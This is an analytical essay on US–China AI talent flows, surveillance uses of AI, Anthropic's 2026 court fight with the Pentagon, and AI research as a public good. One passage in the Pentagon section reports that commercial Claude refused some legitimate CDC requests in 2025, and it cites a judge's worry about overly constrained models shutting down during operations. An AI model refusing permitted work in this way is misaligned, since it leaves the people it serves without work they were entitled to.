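In July 2026, China's State Council published new exit rules that took effect on 15 September. Officials may stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break the rules on importing or exporting technology in a way that may endanger China's "industrial or technological security". People who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian points out that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

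AI staff reportedly face broader limits, even if they have broken no rules. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). On 28 September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. The measures are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted employee's family (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*).

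One cause of official concern was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, includes Bloomberg's warning that limits on leaving China may make ambitious researchers choose early in their careers whether to stay or go. The limits could defeat their purpose, because young researchers who expect to need permission later have a reason to leave while they can, and Chinese scientists abroad have a reason not to return, even as China spends money to bring them back.

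### Where leading AI researchers work

The fullest recent data come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. They studied researchers whose papers were accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 5,823 papers had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them (40 percent). According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the career histories came from OpenReview, a website where researchers submit papers and describe their own careers. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

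The study treats the country of a researcher's first degree as her origin, whatever her citizenship. It continues a series that another think tank, MacroPolo, began with authors from NeurIPS 2019. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
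| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| China's net loss, in percentage points | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| Share of Chinese graduates working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The net loss is the share of all researchers in the group who have a first degree from China minus the share who work there. In 2025 that was 57 percent minus 41 percent, or 16 percentage points. Of the researchers with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked there and 31 percent worked elsewhere. The net loss is smaller than 31 percent partly because it is a share of researchers from every country, and partly because it subtracts the people who came to China from those who left.

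Carnegie's figures imply that about 5,900 of the researchers it traced had earned their first degrees in China. Roughly 1,830 of them worked abroad, while about 100 people with foreign first degrees worked in China, which gives China the study's net loss of 1,729. Those 100 made up 2 or 3 percent of the researchers working in China. The United States had a net gain of 2,145, and about two-thirds of the researchers working there had earned their first degrees in another country.

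The table also shows why the net loss is a poor measure of whether China is keeping its researchers. The net loss hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, although the share of Chinese graduates working in China nearly doubled. There were also many more Chinese graduates in the field, so those working abroad still made up about the same share of all researchers in the table.

The 69 percent figure includes both people who never left China and people who returned, such as someone who leaves Tsinghua University for a doctorate in California and then takes a job in Beijing. Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers are staying because China's AI industry has more jobs and American visas are harder to get, but their data cannot separate the two causes.

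Carnegie also reports that for every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1. These ratios compare where researchers were working, not how many moved each way in a year. Part of the imbalance arises because more than four times as many of the researchers had Chinese first degrees as American ones. After allowing for that, a Chinese graduate was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American graduate was to work in China.

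NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample of the best researchers, and the sample is getting worse as companies publish less. A scientist who develops secret training methods at OpenAI may not appear in the data, while a doctoral student in Beijing who needs publications probably will. Google was the leading institution in the 2022 study, and Peking University is now. Some of that change may be due to Google's stricter rules on publishing rather than to researchers moving.

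The 2022 study in the series also used a much smaller sample, and Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different results for it, with 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate count by The Economist, which found that about half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The exact shares are therefore uncertain by several points, but China's share has clearly grown.

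More than two countries are competing for AI researchers. South Korea kept 77 percent of its graduates, compared with 89 percent for the United States and 60 percent for Europe. Singapore's two main universities entered the top 20 institutions, while Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out. India's share of the researchers fell by two percentage points.

### Whether Chinese researchers leave America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, unlike the NeurIPS comparisons. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 people at American institutions whose first degrees were from China. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. Those 87 included 41 company employees, 40 professors, and six people who were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts.

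The United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers it attracts, but a smaller share now come. In 2019, 56 percent of the Chinese graduates in the sample were at American institutions. By 2025 the share was at most 31 percent, because 69 percent worked in China. A government that looked only at the 87 who stayed could easily miss this decline, because that figure excludes researchers who never came.

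A few departures can also matter a lot. One of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. Two of the ten started companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion for the United States in a June 2026 study of DeepSeek's staff for the Hoover Institution and Stanford. They examined the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

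The 70.3 percent is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 out of 100. Johnston and Zegart sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most were likely to be in China, and Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford were excluded. The study is much better evidence that a company can approach the frontier with mostly home-trained staff. Foreign experience still seems to have helped. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, and only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers.

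Knowledge that American-trained researchers took back to China returned to the United States in another form, because American companies could study what DeepSeek published about R1 for free. By contrast, an earlier version of the study, quoted in Fortune (2026), described the researchers' return to China as a "one-way knowledge transfer".

### Is the competition for talent zero-sum?

Governments want what AI researchers produce, which depends on the researchers' colleagues, their equipment and how widely they share their results. Competition to hire them is therefore not necessarily zero-sum. A researcher can work full-time in only one country at a time, but that country's gain may not equal the other's loss.

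Percentages make competition for AI researchers look more zero-sum than it is, because one country's share can rise only if another's falls. NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of leading researchers in the United States almost certainly grew, even though the U.S. share fell from 46 to 34 percent.

Joy Dantong Ma, who studied these flows at MacroPolo, blamed the "AI race mentality" for the zero-sum view. In MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, she argued that freer movement would strengthen AI research in both countries and make it easier to agree on ethical standards. This was her opinion, but economists have since tested parts of it.

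A country that turns away a skilled foreign worker can lose the job as well. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon (2024) studied American multinational companies after the government cut the yearly limit on H-1B visas from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and after later lotteries for the visas. Companies that could not get visas hired more people in their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. The most international companies hired nearly one person abroad for each visa they were refused.

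In those cases the United States lost both the worker and the job. The study covers skilled workers in general, in a period before the AI boom. AI companies can probably move research abroad just as easily, at least to Canada or Britain. The chip controls now make China less attractive for such research.

The US government treated foreign ties as a danger under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage. Many of its cases against researchers failed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

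Two studies measured the effect on research in the United States and China. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a related campaign in which the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists' foreign links. After the investigations began, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries, especially when the measure of productivity included citations. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that the average quality of publications also fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans.

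Both countries therefore lost research, which could not happen if the contest were strictly zero-sum. Neither study was about AI in particular, and medical research depends more on government grants than AI research does. A government in a race may also accept a loss if its rival loses more, and the two studies do not measure the losses on a common scale. Nor do they count secrets that investigators may have protected. They do show that such policies can harm a country's own research, and officials have to weigh that harm against any gain in security.

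### When migration is cooperation

Governments adopt most policies to attract researchers because they are competing for the same people, but these policies can still benefit both the country that gains a researcher and the one that loses them. The career of Kaiming He, described by 凤凰网, is an example. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks that nearly all generative AI models now draw on. He has since moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. China lost a leading scientist, but Chinese companies can use ResNet as freely as American ones.

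Yang Zhilin moved in the opposite direction, with a similar result. The United States lost a researcher it had trained, but American start-ups can now use Moonshot's open-weight models. However, American developers also face a new competitor.

In both cases, other countries benefited because the researchers or their employers published something. If Kaiming He had invented ResNet at a company that kept it secret, only his employer would have gained. As the leading laboratories publish less, the movement of researchers between countries becomes closer to zero-sum. A government that wants to benefit from researchers who have left therefore has a reason to support open research, even if it doesn't value cooperation for its own sake.

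Migration can benefit both sides without anyone intending it, so mutual benefit alone does not make it fully cooperative. Governments or employers cooperate when they arrange a move so that both gain, for example through a joint professorship, a two-year exchange or a grant that supports work in both countries. Researchers must be able to travel for these arrangements to work, so exit controls and entry bans can prevent them even when both laboratories are willing.

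In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from places where they are in short supply. A similar code for AI could encourage countries that recruit from India or Nigeria to pay for training there or support researchers who return. It would do little about the competition for researchers between the United States and China, since neither government is asking the other to stop recruiting. China is trying to keep its researchers through its own policies, and the United States is considering a fee that would make hiring them more expensive.

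## Surveillance and profit as uses of AI

Employers and funders mostly decide what AI researchers' work is for. In a parochial application, a state or company uses AI to serve its own interests. It may still consider other people's interests, but only as a means to that end. For example, a drug company wants its medicine to work because patients will not pay for one that fails.

A use of AI is parochial if whoever chose it would make the same decision even if its effects on other people changed, as long as their own benefit stayed the same. For example, an agriculture ministry might build a model that tells farmers in one region when to plant and water. The model is local because it is no use anywhere else. If following its advice drained a river that a neighbouring country depends on, the ministry might change the advice for the neighbours' sake, in which case its use of the model would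 be local but not parochial. The use would be both if the ministry carried on until the neighbours threatened to retaliate.

Because the test concerns motive, it does not settle whether a use is harmful:

| Use of AI | Parochial | Harmful | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company develops an effective medicine for the money | Yes | No | No |
| A government tracks its critics to stay in power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
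| A ministry advises one region's farmers and takes care not to hurt the neighbours | No | No | Yes |
| A charity gives away a medical chatbot that recommends wrong doses | No | Yes | No |

The word "itself" in the definition is also ambiguous, since it could mean a government's leaders or the whole country. A government that watches its critics may serve its leaders at the expense of its own country, which has little to do with competition between countries. Building a better air defence is more relevant to that competition, because it may serve the whole country at the expense of a rival.

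Surveillance is not always parochial. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a British survey of professionals, covers systems such as cameras that alert staff when someone crosses an invisible line into a dangerous area. These systems are meant to save the life of the person on camera. The police could use the same cameras to keep protesters out of a square, so one cannot infer the motive from the technology alone.

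### Police contracts and Chinese facial recognition

A police force that buys AI can give the seller data as well as money. Facial recognition improves as a company trains it on more faces, and the police have identity records and street camera footage. A company that gets access to this data through a contract may be able to use what it learns in products for shops and offices. State surveillance can therefore fund AI development and steer it towards what the police want.

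In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in China. They combined news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and 28,023 contracts between those companies and the police or other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

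The study found that the police bought more facial-recognition software after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below the province) had about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more facial-recognition contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Unrest and spending might both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only unrest they could attribute to the weather, which affects whether crowds gather but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. This produced a larger estimated effect of 1.2 to 1.3 contracts.

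The police purchases seem to have helped limit unrest. Some kinds of weather normally bring more unrest, but this effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated considerably more AI than average, and about half as large where they had accumulated both AI and high-resolution cameras. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. However, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it is borderline statistically significant.

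The companies gained too. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had each produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for the government and others for commercial customers such as shops. The contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. Companies without contracts did not appear to lose out.

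The study is better evidence of why the police bought AI than of how much the technology advanced. It counts registered software products, which Beraja and colleagues accept were generally small inventions. They also warn against concluding that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression. The program that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time. The data end in 2020, before chatbots became popular, and the police have less to offer a company that trains models on text than one that trains them on faces.

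Governments in many countries buy AI surveillance technology from China and elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues traced exports using a 2019 Carnegie Endowment bibliography that covers such purchases in 75 countries. The deals include a Huawei "Safe City" system in Laos, Israeli software for Brazil's federal police, and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

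### Computer vision papers and patents

Academic research can also contribute to surveillance, even if no police force has paid for it. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined how research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, reaches surveillance products. They analysed more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* carries the publisher's summary.

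The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents that the researchers examined more closely, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Papers often called people "objects", which obscured this. The United States produced the most papers that led to surveillance patents, followed by China and Britain, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. Microsoft ranked first among institutions, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

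Extracting data about people covers much more than spying on them. A driverless car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. A patent describes something that somebody might build but may never sell. The field also grew greatly over those decades, so a fivefold increase in papers does not by itself show that researchers became more interested in surveillance. The ranking of countries has a similar weakness, because the United States and China produce a great deal of AI research of every kind. Even so, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance AI is a Chinese speciality.

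### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, fought in court over who decides how the state may use a general-purpose model. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

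In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable, though he thought such weapons might one day become critical to national defence.

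The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because the law and military policy already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon. The disagreement mattered mainly for cases that the law allows or does not mention. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last draft "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported.

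The Pentagon has a good argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a company, and a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier may decline work it considers dangerous. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

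The government did much more than change suppliers. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei says the government had previously reserved for adversaries of the United States, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a risk under two laws.

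Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to its models in national security systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating the company as essential. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The designation under the other law remained in force, which a Pentagon official publicly confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms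 Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that remaining designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested AI's unpredictability might justify the designation, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, criticised it.

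Katsas's concern does not apply well to the contractual limits, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The military uses a special version with fewer restrictions, which makes such refusals less likely but not impossible.

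On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. Neither case depends on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave that question to Congress and other courts.

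Competition between American companies has limited what Anthropic could achieve by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. If the other models are good enough, one company's refusal mostly changes which model the government uses. A refusal by every leading company would be harder to get around. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity, but their employers still want the government's business.

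Anthropic's own limits protect Americans from mass surveillance, but its terms include no similar protection for a Brazilian whose messages an American agency collects as foreign intelligence. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work because he wants democracies to defend themselves against autocracies. Many Americans would find that reasonable, but Brazilians may see it as a more restrained form of parochial application.

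### Private value and social value

Companies use AI mostly to earn money. Economists distinguish a project's private value, which is what it earns for its builder, from its social value, which is what it is worth to everyone, including the builder. Two imaginary AI projects might each cost $60 million. One is a tool that writes advertisements, and the other is a phone app that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough.

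| Millions of dollars | Advertising tool | Tuberculosis app |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 60 |
| Private value | 100 | 10 |
| Social value | 120 | 1,000 |
| Builder's profit or loss | 40 | −50 |
| Society's net gain | 60 | 940 |

A company that needs to make a profit will build the advertising tool instead of the tuberculosis app, although society would gain over 15 times as much from the app. Most people with tuberculosis are poor and cannot pay much. Patients who get treatment sooner also infect fewer others, so the app would protect people who never use it, but the company cannot charge them for that.

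If a builder collects a share, s, of a project's social value, V, and the project costs C, the builder profits only if sV is greater than C, but society gains whenever V is greater than C. The app's builder would collect 1 percent of its value, so at a cost of $60 million, the app would have to be worth more than $6 billion for its builder to profit. A government or foundation could solve the problem by contributing a little over $50 million, if it knew which app to fund.

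Companies can also profit from projects that cost more than they are worth to society. Suppose that $70 million of the advertising tool's earnings came from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good tool from a rival. The rival's loss would cancel that $70 million, so the tool would be worth only $50 million to society, less than it cost. Its builder would still make a $40 million profit. Competition therefore sometimes leads companies to duplicate one another's work while more valuable projects go unbuilt.

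### What companies neglect

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2 percent of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They still innovated, because 2 percent of a very large sum can be a fortune. But the share varies widely around that average, and companies have reason to prefer projects that let them keep more of the value.

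Some of the clearest evidence comes from cancer research, where a 2015 study by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies invested less in drugs that needed long trials. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, so a long trial leaves them fewer years to sell the drug before the patent expires. Trials take longest for early-stage cancers, because most patients survive for years whether or not the drug works. AI can help design a drug more quickly, but researchers still have to wait to find out whether patients live longer, so companies that use AI face much the same incentive.

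In 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI papers from companies and universities. Company researchers covered a narrower range. They concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses in fields such as health. Company papers were also more influential. The comparison is old, and companies have since become much more interested in medicine. It also covers only published papers, which represent company research less well now that companies keep more of it secret.

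Some of this pattern may be a sensible division of labour, since society loses little if universities study what companies ignore. But a university cannot match the salaries or computing power of a frontier company, so the arrangement becomes less reliable as AI research grows more expensive.

### Competition makes AI cheaper

Defenders of the profit motive can reply that companies competing for customers spread AI faster than any public programme could. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. For example, answering a doctoral-level science test question with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was far faster than Epoch AI's average. Better chips and methods also lower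 prices, so competition is not the only cause, but it gives companies a strong reason to pass the savings on.

Competition lowers the price of AI, which makes some neglected projects worth building, especially those that need little besides AI. If the tuberculosis app's only cost were running AI models, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would bring it from $60 million to below $10 million in about eight and a half months, and the app would then make a profit without a subsidy. But if $50 million of the cost went to recording patients' coughs and testing the app in clinics, cheaper models could not bring the total below $50 million.

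Falling prices also make surveillance cheaper. If each answer cost as much as one on the science test, using a model to answer one question about each of roughly 340 million Americans would have cost a government about $100 million at the January 2025 price and about $136,000 at the later one. A real file on a person would take many more questions, but the price would have fallen just as steeply. High costs once protected people from mass surveillance even where the law did not, and that protection is disappearing.

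### The part played by international competition

Easing rivalry between countries would probably not make domestic surveillance rarer, although it should if parochial applications are a mark of the competitive scenario. The Chinese police in the study by Beraja and colleagues bought facial recognition after protests in their own prefectures, and would have had the same reason to buy it if no other country had an AI industry. Governments can also cooperate on surveillance. When a company in one country supplies cameras to the police in another, both sides gain, possibly at the expense of the people on camera.

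Foreign rivalry matters more for autonomous weapons, since armies want them largely because of other armies. This rivalry can also make a government's other demands harder to resist. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. The court weighed the harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". That reasoning gave the Pentagon more freedom in a dispute partly about surveillance of Americans.

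The gap between private and social value does not depend on foreign rivalry either. The tuberculosis app would go unbuilt even in a world with only one country. Rivalry between states can reduce profits. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Rivalry can also lead governments to fund things that companies neglect. The American military's research agency, DARPA, funded the early internet for defence reasons, and people all over the world now use it.

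A race probably makes companies less patient. A company that expects a rival to overtake it in three months has little to spare for a project that would take five years to pay off, however useful. But the rival could just as easily be in the same city as abroad. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to stop police forces from buying facial recognition or to get the tuberculosis app built. Lawmakers can restrict what the police buy, and public funders can pay for the app, whether or not the two governments reach an agreement.

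## Which parts of AI are global public goods

A public funder can pay for a useful project that companies neglect, but if the project would help ten countries, each government may wait for another to pay. Economists associate this problem with public goods, which they identify by two tests. Neither test depends on whether a government provides the good.

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others. Two people cannot eat the same grain of rice, but any number can enjoy the same symphony. A good is excludable if somebody can keep people from using it. A landowner can fence a field, but a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the economist Paul Samuelson described goods without rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability a few years later.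 Together the tests give four kinds of goods:

| | Someone can keep people out | Nobody can keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: an hour on an AI chip | Common-pool good: the time of volunteers who check bug reports for free software |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a safety method that a company shares only with its partners | Public good: the same method after publication |

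Publishing the safety method makes it a public good without changing the method itself. Technology can also change how a good is classified. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital broadcasters can lock out people who have not paid. The law can change the classification too, since a patent lets an inventor stop others from using an idea that anyone can read about.

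### Why countries leave the cost to others

Suppose a piece of research would make AI models safer in ten countries. It costs 100 and is worth 20 to each country. Together they would gain 200, but a country that paid alone would lose 80. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 10 and come out 10 ahead. But a country that refused to pay while the other nine went ahead would gain the full 20. Each country would therefore like to free-ride, and if they all try to, nobody does the research.

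Six of the ten countries could fund the project alone, paying about 16.7 each and still coming out 3.3 ahead. If each promised to pay only if the other five did, none could gain by dropping out, because the project would collapse. The other four countries would still get 20 each without paying, so governments might spend a long time arguing about which six should pay.

Now suppose one country values the research at 120. It can pay the whole cost without anyone's cooperation and still come out 20 ahead, while the other nine gain 180 between them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative borrows the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and reason to supply a public good whatever others do. It suggests that great powers might supply AI safety this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves.

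Samuelson's condition gives the right amount of a public good. The world should keep adding to the supply until the cost of one more unit equals the sum of what that unit is worth to everyone:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to country i, or the most it would give up for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. For a private good, only the buyer's benefit counts, because nobody else can use the same unit. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) describes the condition as part of the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, but only where the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's choices.

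If the ten countries could fund several studies at 100 each, the first might be worth 20 to each country, the second 12 and the third 6. The totals are 200, 120 and 60, so the world should pay for two studies. If one of the ten instead valued the first at 120 and the second at 70, it would pay only for the first, even though the second would be worth 178 to all ten together. Even a country willing to act alone may therefore fund too few studies.

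### Three ways contributions add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other possibilities, in which the amount depends only on the largest contribution or only on the smallest. The economist Scott Barrett later applied the same division to countries. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of that name, gives examples of each. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1, the results are:

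| Rule | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 | Slowing climate change |
| Best single effort | 5 | Diverting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | 1 | Eradicating polio |

Each rule gives countries a different reason to hold back. Under total effort, a country that contributes nothing still benefits from what the others do, which can produce a prisoner's dilemma. When only the best effort counts, a second success adds nothing. If two countries each value a safety result at 120 and it costs 100 to produce, each would rather let the other produce it, and both may wait. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that does less than the others lowers the total to its own level, so it cannot benefit from their extra effort. It has a reason to do its part if it expects them to do theirs, as in a stag hunt.

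Hirshleifer showed that the shortage of a public good tends to be smallest under the weakest-link rule, larger when total effort counts, and largest when only the best effort counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments where people took turns contributing.

Weakest-link goods are still fragile, because the others can't make up for one participant's failure. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran experiments in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did more damage under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule. Countries that tried to keep AI below a dangerous level of capability would face a similar problem, since nobody knows where that level is.

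### Sorting the products of AI research

| | Does use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep people out? | How contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No | Best effort to discover it, weakest link to apply it |
| AlphaFold's protein structures | No | Not once people have copies | Best single effort |
| Shared incident reports | No | Yes, if members share them privately | Total effort |
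| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Not a public good |
| Restraint in building dangerous systems | No | No | Weakest link or total effort |

An alignment method fits two of the rules. Only one laboratory has to discover the method for everyone to know about it. But if a single badly aligned model could cause a disaster, people are safe only when every laboratory capable of building such a model applies the method. Applying it may take time and computing power, so publishing the method doesn't ensure that every laboratory will use it.

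AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. DeepMind and EMBL, a government-funded European biology laboratory, put its predictions for over 200 million proteins in a free database. The database has more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. In March 2026 the two organisations, with Nvidia and Seoul National University, added 1.7 million predictions of how pairs of identical proteins fit together.

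Recreating the new data would take about 17 million hours on AI chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $34 million, far too much for a biologist who wants to look up one protein. Nvidia provided computing infrastructure for the project. It sells AI chips, so it also gains when scientists see what its chips can do, which may make it a privileged group of one.

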